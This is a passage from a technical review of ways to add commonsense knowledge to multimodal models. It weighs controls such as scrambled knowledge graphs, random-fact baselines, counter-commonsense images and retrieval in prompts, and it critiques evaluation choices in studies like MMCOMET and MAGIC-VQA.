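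The results show that these controls can change how we interpret a gain of this size. We cannot tell from them how LXMERT would have behaved, because GQA does not need outside facts and this method changes the answer vectors instead of the words in the training text.

### Scrambled knowledge graphs

Researchers working on text-only models have tested scrambled knowledge more often. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) studied two systems that combine BERT with a network that reads part of ConceptNet for each question. They trained each system with the real graph, froze it, and tested it with a damaged graph. They damaged every link in one of five ways, and separately replaced the network's summary of the graph with zeros. The table shows the results for MHGRN, the stronger of the two systems, on CommonsenseQA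 and on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science.

| Graph | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (BERT alone) | 53.41% | 62.00% |
| Original ConceptNet | 57.21% | 68.00% |
| Relations swapped between links | 53.42% | 67.30% |
| Each relation replaced with the least plausible one | 52.22% | 67.60% |
| Links redirected to unrelated entries | 52.22% | 67.00% |
| All but ten links deleted | 51.00% | 67.60% |
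| Relations replaced by a program trained to keep accuracy high | 55.52% | 67.70% |
| Graph summary replaced with zeros | 53.99% | 66.40% |

On CommonsenseQA, simple damage to the links wiped out the gain, so the system depended on them. On OpenBookQA, the system kept 5.6 points of its 6-point gain with almost every link deleted, so the facts in ConceptNet cannot have produced most of that gain. It still kept 4.4 points when zeros replaced the graph summary. The remaining gain may have come from training BERT together with a second network, which could have changed BERT itself.

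Raman and colleagues emphasise the program that learned, by trial and error, to replace relations with implausible ones while keeping accuracy high. They describe accuracy on CommonsenseQA with the altered graph as slightly below accuracy with the original. But the original graph had raised MHGRN's accuracy 3.80 points above BERT alone, and the altered graph lost 1.69 of those points, or about 45% of the gain. Because the program searched specifically for changes that would not reduce accuracy, its success shows that a graph can look like nonsense to people and still work, but not that the graph's content is generally irrelevant.

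The researchers also asked three people to rate the chains of links that MHGRN weighted most heavily, for 30 correctly answered questions from each test. With the original graph, the average relevance rating on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.081 on CommonsenseQA and 0.111 on OpenBookQA. The raters agreed only slightly, but the low scores are a reason to be careful with examples in which a model appears to have used a sensible fact. A heavily weighted triple is not necessarily why the model chose its answer.

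Systems that do depend on the graph may use it in a simple way. In *GNN is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a simple network that counts over the graph and found that it outperformed all existing graph reasoning modules on both CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. They concluded that those modules may do little more than count. Counting links could work well on CommonsenseQA, even if the model understood none of the facts, because the question writers started from linked concepts.

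In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested five methods that add facts about the things mentioned in a text. They replaced each matching fact with a random one from the same knowledge base, during both fine-tuning and testing. Across 12 datasets, the differences were mostly within one point. On a test of sorting names into types, ERNIE, which adds graph vectors to BERT, scored 75.33 with matching facts, 75.37 with random ones and 75.07 with random noise instead of facts (the score combines missed and false labels). BERT alone scored 73.56. Fu and colleagues suspect that the added material acts like data augmentation, in which slightly altered training examples make a model more robust. They also built a smaller, cleaner graph of general concepts, and report that matching facts from it beat random ones.

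The results from Fu and colleagues apply only partly to LXMERT. The methods they tested mostly add factual knowledge, and they tested them only in fine-tuning, where Shevchenko and colleagues found almost no gain either. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that adding knowledge in pretraining has had some success. They also took the scores for plain BERT from other teams' papers, so differences in training could explain part of the apparent gain from random facts.

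Scrambling has very different effects in different systems. The table gives the share of the original gain that remained.

| System and test | What was scrambled | Share of the gain that remained |
|---|---|---|
| MHGRN, CommonsenseQA | Relations, at test time | 0% |
| KRISP, OK-VQA | Links between concepts | 29% |
| Extended Pythia, GQA | Answer vectors | 55% |
| MHGRN, OpenBookQA | Relations, at test time | 88% |
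| ERNIE, sorting names into types | Facts, in fine-tuning and testing | 102% |

KRISP is the only system in the table that researchers tested on OK-VQA. But it looks up information in its graph while answering, so its result is weak evidence about a method that only shifts word vectors during training.

A drop in accuracy after damaging a frozen model's graph shows that the model relies on the graph, but the size of the drop can exaggerate how much the graph had helped. The model has learned to use the graph, so scrambled input may mislead it. With all but ten links deleted, MHGRN did worse on CommonsenseQA than BERT alone. Training a new model on the damaged graph avoids this problem. It is also the only option for the alignment method, because the finished LXMERT has no graph to damage.

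### Changing the knowledge source

If specific knowledge caused a gain, changing that knowledge should change which questions improve. Oltramari, Francis and colleagues (2022) interpret the CommonsenseQA results of Ma and colleagues this way in *Generalizable Neuro-symbolic Systems for Commonsense Question Answering*.

The gains by question type are weaker evidence that the added knowledge caused the improvement than they appear, because largely the same types did relatively well with ConceptNet and with ATOMIC. The correlation between the two sets of changes is 0.84. This figure depends heavily on two very small types and may be partly chance, but it does not suggest that each source improved its own kind of question. The two sources were also added to the model by different methods.

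Shevchenko and colleagues could have run a cleaner version of this test, because they trained LXMERT on ConceptNet and on Wikidata with the same method. If the added knowledge caused the gain, Wikidata should help more with questions about geography and brands, and ConceptNet more with questions about everyday objects. But they published accuracy by OK-VQA category only for ConceptNet.

### Setting commonsense against the picture

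Most photographs agree with commonsense, so a model that says a banana is yellow may have got the colour from the image or recalled what colour bananas are. To tell these apart, *ROME* (Zhou, Lai and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,563 generated images that contradict commonsense, such as a goldfish lying next to its bowl or a pizza larger than a chair.

For most of the images, they started from a dataset that records how often objects in photographs have each colour, shape and material. They kept cases where one value covered at least 80% of examples, then used an image generator to show the object with the rarest value instead, such as a blue tyre. Software and then human annotators removed pictures in which the object or its odd property was unclear. Two of the researchers made the images about size and position by hand.

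The test uses two kinds of yes/no question. Questions about the norm include "In general, is the color of a clementine normally orange?" and the same question with "black". Questions about the image include whether the clementine in it is orange and whether it is black. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly, so always answering "yes" scores 0% and random guessing scores 25% on average.

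| Model | Knows the norm (blank image) | Knows the norm (contradicting image) | Reads the odd property |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 32.31% | 9.66% | 63.72% |
| LLaVA | 31.41% | 28.09% | 0.13% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 28.53% | 18.11% | 35.83% |
| ALBEF | 14.01% | 0.51% | 44.53% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 10.89% | 4.41% | 5.31% |
| BLIP-2 | 5.82% | 2.48% | 27.80% |

The models date from 2021 to 2023, so their scores don't show how well current models perform. Strict scoring also lowered the scores. LLaVA often did not begin its answers with "yes" or "no", which counted as an error, but when the researchers asked it 20 open questions about typical properties, it gave sensible answers to 75%. Several models gave contradictory answers within a pair, for example by agreeing both that the chair was larger than the pizza and that it was smaller.

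InstructBLIP gives the clearest example of commonsense and perception conflicting. It identified colours, shapes and materials correctly 77% of the time on 100 ordinary images, but only about 62% of the time on images where these were unusual. Its score on what is normal also fell from 32.31% to 9.66% when it was shown pictures that contradicted the norm. Some of the gap in recognition may come from the generated images being harder to recognise, although people had checked them.

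ROME appeared after the LXMERT study, but its design could be used to test any model with added knowledge. If the added facts are useful, the model should answer more questions about what is usual correctly and still recognize what odd images show as well as before. If it gets worse on odd images, it has learned to rely on what is usual instead of looking. This habit would also raise accuracy on OK-VQA, because its photographs mostly show ordinary scenes, and the gain would look like better reasoning.

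### Which conclusion each kind of evidence allows

| Evidence | What it can establish | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Larger gain on some question types | Where the model improved | Any cause that affects those questions more |
| Better probes and nearest neighbours | The vectors contain more information about words | The model makes no use of it when answering |
| Gain disappears after related entries are deleted | Something in those entries mattered | Word meanings mattered, and no fact did |
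| Shuffled or random vectors give the same gain | The content of the knowledge did not cause it | The content would help in another design |
| Plain word vectors give the same gain | The knowledge graph was unnecessary | The model learned some commonsense from text |
| Accuracy falls when a frozen model gets a damaged graph | The model relies on the graph | It uses the graph only for counting links |
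| More norms recalled, odd images read as well as before | The model knows more and still uses the picture | The knowledge came from another part of the training |

To show that facts from ConceptNet made LXMERT answer better, Shevchenko and colleagues would need at least two results. Numberbatch would have to beat plain word vectors, and deleting particular links while keeping the words would have to lower accuracy on the questions that depend on those links. The first comparison is feasible. The team's reduced pretraining took about four days on two GPUs, so testing random, shuffled and plain word vectors with three seeds each would take nine runs, or about 36 days on the same hardware, plus the search for λ. The second test would require more questions like the nutrition ones than OK-VQA contains.

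## Supplying commonsense facts in the prompt instead of in training

Each control for the alignment method requires a new round of pretraining, because the method stores the knowledge in LXMERT's weights. The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and write the facts into its input, next to the image and the question. A researcher can then try a different set of facts by rerunning the test. Davis and colleagues describe this as the most common way to add outside information at the input stage, and note that it may require no change to the network.

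VLC-BERT also received facts at question time, but it had to be trained to use them. Newer systems give the facts as ordinary text to much larger models, which have billions of parameters and fixed weights. Davis and colleagues say the main difficulty is that some of the retrieved text is irrelevant or noisy. Mahmud and colleagues write that, with images, retrieved facts may not fit the scene or may make a model more likely to describe things that are not there.

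### Finding facts by vector similarity

A program cannot put all 1.33 million triples of the knowledge graph ATOMIC2020 into a prompt, so it must pick a few for each question. Networks such as CLIP turn images and sentences into vectors in one shared space, where a photograph of a bus lies close to the words "ride the bus". The program computes a vector for every phrase in the graph in advance. For each question, it then finds the phrases whose vectors are nearest to those of the image and the question.

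Kim, Cabral and colleagues (2026), in *MMCOMET*, rank phrases by the sum of two distances, where each *E* is a vector:

s = ‖E_image − E_phrase‖ + ‖E_question − E_phrase‖

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the image has the vector (1, 0) and the question has (0.8, 0.6). The phrase "reaches school by bus", at (0.96, 0.28), is 0.28 from the image and 0.36 from the question, so *s* is 0.64. The phrase "bake a cake", at (0, 1), is 1.41 from the image and 0.89 from the question, so *s* is 2.31. The bus phrase goes into the prompt because its score is lower. Kim and colleagues tried three other ranking methods and found negligible differences.

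A phrase can resemble a picture in this way without helping to answer the question. In one of the team's examples, the question is "Will these people board the bus?" The model answered no without added knowledge and correctly answered yes after receiving "reaches school by bus" and a phrase about getting from one place to another. Neither phrase indicates whether these people will board, so the mention of bus travel alone may have changed the answer.

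### A knowledge graph with pictures

ATOMIC2020 contains only text. Kim and colleagues linked its phrases to images, so that a program can find a phrase by searching for pictures similar to the one in the question. For concrete phrases, they searched collections of captioned photographs with CLIP. For abstract ones, such as emotions and intentions, they used web image search, which covered about 72% of the phrases. The result, MMCOMET, has 989,408 triples of 19 relation types and about 3.9 million images.

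Three annotators checked the top seven images for each of 1,140 phrases. For 86.9% of the phrases, at least five of the seven images matched at least partly, and for 70.1% at least five matched fully. Abstract phrases were harder to match, such as "leap year", for which the search found pictures from a film of that name.

At question time, the program finds the 15 images in the graph most similar to the question's image, collects their phrases and ranks them by *s*. Kim and colleagues compared three conditions: no added knowledge (the baseline), text triples from ATOMIC2020, and phrases from MMCOMET.

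### Choosing reasons in VCR

The main test was choosing reasons in VCR. Models normally see the correct answer at this stage, but Kim and colleagues withheld it so that models couldn't use it as a shortcut. The models had to choose the best of four reasons from only the question and the image.

| Model | No facts | Text triples | Image-linked phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.3% | 62.7% (−2.6) | 66.4% (+1.1) |
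| Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.1% | 71.1% (−1.0) | 72.4% (+0.3) |
| InternVL3-38B | 73.8% | 74.1% (+0.3) | 75.3% (+1.5) |

The test has 26,534 questions. If 15% of answers changed, the standard error of a gain would be about 0.24 points, or somewhat more because several questions share a scene. The gains of 0.3 points are therefore within the noise, but the larger changes are not. For each model, the table shows the best of several setups, some with worked examples in the prompt and some without, which may slightly exaggerate the gains.

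The loss of 2.6 points is the clearest evidence that irrelevant facts do harm, because the smaller Qwen model did worse with the triples even though the prompt included instructions to treat them as weak background knowledge and to ignore any that were irrelevant, vague or not supported by the image.

Kim and colleagues attribute the better results of the third condition to visual grounding, meaning the links between phrases and images. But the two conditions with added knowledge differed in other ways too:

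- **Amount of text.** The text condition inserted five triples and the image-linked condition ten phrases. The team describes the amounts as equal, which is true in one sense because each triple contains two phrases. But ten phrases chosen one by one could cover ten situations, while five triples cover five, and the triples also contain relations.
- **Search method.** The program found the triples using the text of the question alone. It found the phrases using the image and the question.
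- **Wording of the prompt.** With phrases, the prompt described the knowledge as coming "from visually similar situations" and asked for the reason that best explains the specific scene, actions and relationships. With triples, it asked for the reason most specific to the visible scene.

Prompt wording could have affected the results of the image captioning test. The baseline prompt only asked for a natural one-sentence caption, while the prompts with triples or phrases also told the model to leave out uncertain, speculative or invisible details. The smaller Qwen model scored 0.232 without facts, 0.346 with triples and 0.372 with phrases on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions. Kim and colleagues noticed that the baseline's captions tended to over-describe minor objects, which the extra instructions discourage. A baseline with the same instructions and an empty list of facts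 would have shown how much of the gain came from the facts.

The content of the phrases seems to matter less than one would expect. The team removed physical, social or event knowledge from the graph, one kind at a time. The smaller Qwen model's VCR accuracy stayed between 66.3% and 66.5% each time, against 66.4% with the full graph. InternVL lost at most 0.4 points of its 1.5-point gain. No single kind of knowledge was responsible for the gain, but this does not show that the facts were useless, because other phrases replaced the removed ones.

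The images mattered more, since the smaller Qwen model scored 64.4% with only those from captioned collections and 63.1% with only those from web search, both below the baseline's 65.3%. The benefit therefore depends on fairly small details of the search. Giving each question the phrases retrieved for a different picture would have tested the team's explanation directly.

The smaller Qwen model was the only one tested on both VCR and VQA v2, and most VQA v2 questions need no outside knowledge. Its accuracy on VQA v2 rose from 68.60% to 69.74%, a gain of 1.14 points, compared with 1.1 points on VCR. Kim and colleagues write that MMCOMET is most effective when a task requires commonsense reasoning beyond perception, but this model gained about the same amount on both benchmarks.

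### Question types and ambiguity

Kim and colleagues also sorted the VCR questions by keywords into the seven types that the test's developers had defined. The developers never released their complete keyword lists, so Kim and colleagues read through questions and extended the lists themselves. Their groups were quite different from the developers'.

| Type | Share in the original sorting | Share in the new sorting |
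|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 38% | 37.5% |
| Activity | 24% | 14.7% |
| What happens before or after | 13% | 4.9% |
| Mental states | 8% | 5.1% |
| People's roles | 7% | 0.5% |
| The scene | 5% | 9.9% |
| Hypothetical situations | 5% | 4.7% |
| No type matched | | 22.8% |

The analysis leaves out role questions because there were so few. Accuracy rose on most of the other question types, including explanation, activity and mental states. VCR has no comparison group, so the breakdown cannot show whether the gain was selective or uniform.

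A second analysis sorts the questions by how unsure the baseline was. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the baseline gives to its two favourite options, then

ambiguity = 1 − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

A question with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.42 has an ambiguity of 0.94, and one with 0.95 and 0.02 has an ambiguity of 0.07. The advantage of image-linked phrases over the baseline grew steadily with ambiguity. Their advantage over text triples reached about 4 points among the most ambiguous questions, where the triples also fell furthest below the baseline.

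Kim and colleagues conclude that visual grounding is especially important for harder questions. But almost any change to a prompt has the most effect on questions where the model is undecided, because its answer is easy to change. Useful phrases would therefore help most on these questions and misleading triples would hurt most, which is what the team found. A question can also be ambiguous because the film scene is dark or crowded, and then the model lacks a clear view rather than an everyday fact.

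The team also compared average ambiguity with accuracy across the question types. The correlation was −0.88 for the baseline and −0.65 with image-linked phrases. They interpret the weaker correlation as a sign that the phrases partly offset the difficulty of ambiguous questions. But each correlation uses only seven points, and the 95% interval around −0.65 runs from about −0.94 to +0.20, so the difference may be due to chance.

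### A router that can add nothing

MMStar is a multiple-choice test with six question types, including perception, mathematics and logical reasoning. Kim and colleagues used 500 of its questions, and their results allow a comparison between questions that might need commonsense and questions that probably do not. The accuracies they published as fractions fit only one plausible set of question counts, which adds up to 500. The table shows how many questions Qwen3-VL-32B answered correctly.

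| Question type | Questions | No facts | All facts | Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse perception | 88 | 67 | 66 | 69 |
| Fine-grained perception | 85 | 63 | 61 | 63 |
| Instance reasoning | 87 | 71 | 69 | 70 |
| Logical reasoning | 68 | 47 | 49 | 50 |
| Mathematics | 84 | 63 | 59 | 64 |
| Science and technology | 88 | 47 | 46 | 47 |
| All | 500 | 358 | 350 | 363 |

Adding phrases to every question lowered overall accuracy from 71.6% to 70.0%. Accuracy on logical reasoning rose from 69.1% to 72.1%, but this is a gain of only two questions. If those were the only two logical-reasoning answers that changed, both would change in the same direction by luck half the time.

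The router is a small network that decides, for each question, which phrases to add. It chooses among seven combinations of physical, social and event knowledge, and it can also choose to add nothing. To train it, the team first ran the vision-language model on each training question with every combination. They then measured how far each combination widened or narrowed the gap between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one. If *p* is the model's probability for an option, the usefulness of combination *r* is

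u_r = [log p_r(correct) − log p_r(best wrong)] − [log p₀(correct) − log p₀(best wrong)]

where *p*₀ is the probability without facts. Suppose the model gives the correct option 0.4 and the best wrong option 0.5 without facts, and 0.6 and 0.3 with social knowledge. The first bracket is log 2, or 0.69, and the second is log 0.8, or −0.22, so *u* is 0.92. The router learns to predict *u* from the image, the question, the phrases and the baseline's confidence. If the highest prediction is below a threshold, the system keeps the baseline's answer.

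Kim and colleagues split the 500 questions into five parts and tested the router on each part after training it on the others. The next table gives the change in correct answers from the baseline for four models.

| Model | All facts, logical reasoning (68) | All facts, other types (432) | Router, logical reasoning (68) | Router, other types (432) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +2 | −10 | +3 | +2 |
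| LLaVA-1.6-34B | +3 | −20 | +5 | −4 |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | −2 | −7 | +1 | −1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −1 | −7 | +1 | +2 |

With all facts added, every model lost accuracy overall, mostly on questions outside logical reasoning. The router removed nearly all of this harm. It also came closest to improving only logical reasoning, with ten more correct answers there across the four models and one fewer on everything else. *D*, the difference between the two accuracy gains, is about 3.7 points. That is only about 1.5 standard errors from zero if 15% of answers changed and the four models are treated as independent. They probably aren't independent, since all four answered the same 68 logical reasoning questions. Logical reasoning is also an imperfect stand-in for commonsense, since a puzzle can require logic without any everyday fact.

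Unlike the baseline, the router was trained on the correct answers to 400 MMStar questions at a time and could pick among answers from eight versions of the prompt. A trained router might gain a little from that choice even if the phrases were meaningless. Running the same router on random phrases would show how much.

On the other two tests, the router gained at most 0.10 points on VCR and 1.14 on VQA v2. Commonsense should matter more for VCR, so selective use of knowledge should have produced the larger gain there. Kim and colleagues describe the router as recovering or slightly exceeding the baseline, and take this as evidence for selective use of knowledge "rather than a large accuracy gain".

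### MAGIC-VQA

Yang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAGIC-VQA*, reported much larger gains with the plain text of ATOMIC2020. Two of the researchers later worked on MMCOMET. Their system prepares the prompt in several steps:

1. BLIP-2, an image-captioning model, writes a caption. A program then finds the 30 triples nearest to the image, the 30 nearest to the question and the 30 nearest to the caption.
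2. It drops weak matches and keeps about six triples in a fixed mix of physical, event and social knowledge.
3. It rewrites the triples as sentences and labels each one as highly relevant, relevant or less relevant.
4. A small graph network, which receives the image, question, caption and sentences, gives each candidate answer a confidence score.
5. The vision-language model receives all of this and writes out its reasoning before it answers.

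Each triple's relevance label depends on how its similarity score compares with the dataset average. Triples more than half a standard deviation above the average get the top label. Because the scores are roughly normally distributed, about 31% of the triples would get this label even if none of them were useful.

Yang and colleagues ran their main experiments on ScienceQA (school science questions, limited to those with images), TextVQA (questions about writing in photographs) and MMMU (college-level questions about images such as medical scans and sheet music).

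| Test | Model | No facts | Facts and labels | Confidence scores as well | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | Qwen2-VL | 71.39% | 75.95% | 77.12% | 5.73 |
| ScienceQA | GPT-4o-mini | 76.45% | 81.22% | 82.50% | 6.05 |
| TextVQA | Qwen2-VL | 75.30% | 78.90% | 79.80% | 4.50 |
| TextVQA | GPT-4o-mini | 78.98% | 82.13% | 83.37% | 4.39 |
| MMMU | Qwen2-VL | 51.10% | 57.42% | 58.72% | 7.62 |
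| MMMU | GPT-4o-mini | 55.89% | 60.87% | 61.03% | 5.14 |

Accuracy rose for both models in every subcategory of all three tests. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that commonsense helps throughout, and they explain the larger gains after seeing the results. In ScienceQA, for example, they attribute the notable improvement in the language-related subcategories to context-sensitive reasoning. But 70% of the facts for ScienceQA concerned physical objects, so one would not have expected those subcategories to improve.

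The team describes MMMU as going beyond everyday commonsense, yet Qwen2-VL gained more on it than on either of the other tests. Such a uniform gain suggests a cause that affects every question, which could be the system's caption, its confidence scores or its instruction to reason before answering. The paper prints the full prompt only for MAGIC-VQA, so it is unclear which of these the baseline also had.

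The facts can also help by naming the answer. The example prompt in the paper asks which ocean the prime meridian crosses. None of the six sentences mentions the prime meridian, but two name the Atlantic Ocean, the correct answer, and none names the Indian or Pacific Ocean.

Yang and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of the facts' content from these general effects. They gave five models one kind of fact at a time, keeping the number of facts the same. The table shows the average gain compared with giving no facts.

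| Test | Physical facts | Event facts | Social facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 3.25 | 1.18 | 1.84 |
| TextVQA | 1.68 | 2.33 | 1.89 |
| MMMU | 2.88 | 3.15 | 3.36 |

All 45 combinations of model, test and kind of fact beat the baseline. On ScienceQA, physical facts helped more than the other two kinds with every model, so part of the gain seems to depend on content. But facts about events and social life also improved science answers, with gains more than a third as large as those from physical facts. On the other two tests, the three kinds differed little. A control using random sentences of the same length would have shown how much of the gain remains when the content is irrelevant.

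### Choices fitted to the test sets

Yang and colleagues based the mix of facts for each test on its questions. They had GPT-4 classify the questions by the kind of commonsense they required, with the correct answer included in the prompt. They then set the proportions of physical, event and social facts to 70:15:15 for ScienceQA, 20:60:20 for TextVQA and equal thirds for MMMU. The paper does not specify whether they later measured accuracy on the same questions.

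The leak is small, because almost nothing can be learned about any single answer from three proportions per test. But the system was still adapted to each test in a way that would not be possible with questions from an unknown source. The choice of proportions also affected accuracy. Qwen2-VL scored 75.11% on ScienceQA with a 4:1:1 mix of physical, event and social facts, but 72.41% with a 1:3:2 mix, which is only about one point above its score without facts.

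The team also varied the number of triples from 0 to 10 and chose six, which gave the highest accuracy with both models. Accuracy fell with more than six, which they attributed to irrelevant or redundant facts. As with the choice of λ for LXMERT, choosing the number this way may overstate the gain somewhat.

A more serious concern is that the paper gives the graph network's size, learning rate and number of training rounds, but not which questions it trained on. The network's confidence scores go directly into the prompt, so if it trained on the test questions, it could pass on the right answers. The paper refers to "the teacher model", a term that probably comes from the researchers' earlier system in Yang, Luo and Han (2025), *Multimodal Commonsense Knowledge Distillation for Visual Question Answering (Student Abstract)*, in which a graph network taught a student model on ScienceQA. For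 TextVQA and MMMU, the team measured accuracy on the validation sets, which developers normally use to adjust a system during training.

However, a leak through the scores could not explain most of the improvement. Adding facts and labels to the prompt raised results by between 3.15 and 6.32 points, and then adding the scores raised them by another 0.16 to 1.30.

The 2024 models in MAGIC-VQA gained several times as much as the newer models in MMCOMET. The comparison is loose because the tests and methods differ, but it fits the KRISP results, in which a knowledge graph helped less when the model had already learned more.

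### Where strong models still fail

Adding facts can only correct errors caused by missing facts, which seem to be a small share of current models' errors on easy visual questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One example shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question, the average fell to 85.8%.

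Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Extra reasoning time helped far less on these questions than on text and symbolic ones, which suggests the models had misread the picture before they began to reason. For example, telling a model what mugs are for would not help it count the mugs without steam.

The 73% share depends partly on how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only starting questions that at least one of five models from early 2026 got wrong in four tries, so the test concentrates on known weaknesses. Only 16 of the 544 questions are in the commonsense and physical reasoning category, which covers things like gravity. A test with more commonsense questions would probably produce more commonsense errors.

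*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) finds a different balance among the causes of 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models on 522 tasks that require an intuitive understanding of a scene. Perception caused 53% of the errors and abstract reasoning only 5%. Another 41% were failures to infer something that the picture does not show directly. Everyday knowledge might help with some of the causes, such as misjudging people's intentions and overlooking hidden quantities. But the two most common single causes were missing a decisive visual cue (21%) and misidentifying an object, a person or someone's role (20%).

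Models also tend to fail on different questions. *HumanVQA* includes 518 questions that at least 85% of people answered correctly. Eleven strong models all answered 261 of them correctly, and only two questions were missed by nine or more of the models. If the models all lacked the same everyday facts, they should miss the same questions more often. Their errors on these questions look more like mistakes in reading the picture. *HumanSightBench* (2026) likewise reports consistent weaknesses on 2,876 perception questions that are easy for people, from reading text to following objects.

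Misreading an image also affects which facts are retrieved. MMCOMET finds its phrases with an older version of CLIP, which Kim and colleagues chose because they had millions of images to process. If CLIP mistakes a tennis match for badminton, the prompt will contain badminton phrases, and a vision-language model that had recognised the sport correctly may become less confident that it is tennis.

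The results from *Humanity's First Exam* also leave little room for added facts to improve accuracy on easy questions. The top five models get 2% to 4% of them wrong on a single try. If perception causes 73% of those errors, as it does across all 18 models, the other causes together account for about 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points. Even if added facts corrected all of these remaining errors, the gain would be hard to detect with 544 questions.

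Easy perception questions would still be a useful comparison group for testing added knowledge, and OK-VQA lacks one. Researchers could add the same number of retrieved facts to perception and commonsense questions. A gain on a perception question, such as the mug question, could not come from the content of the facts, and a loss would measure how much irrelevant text distracts the model.
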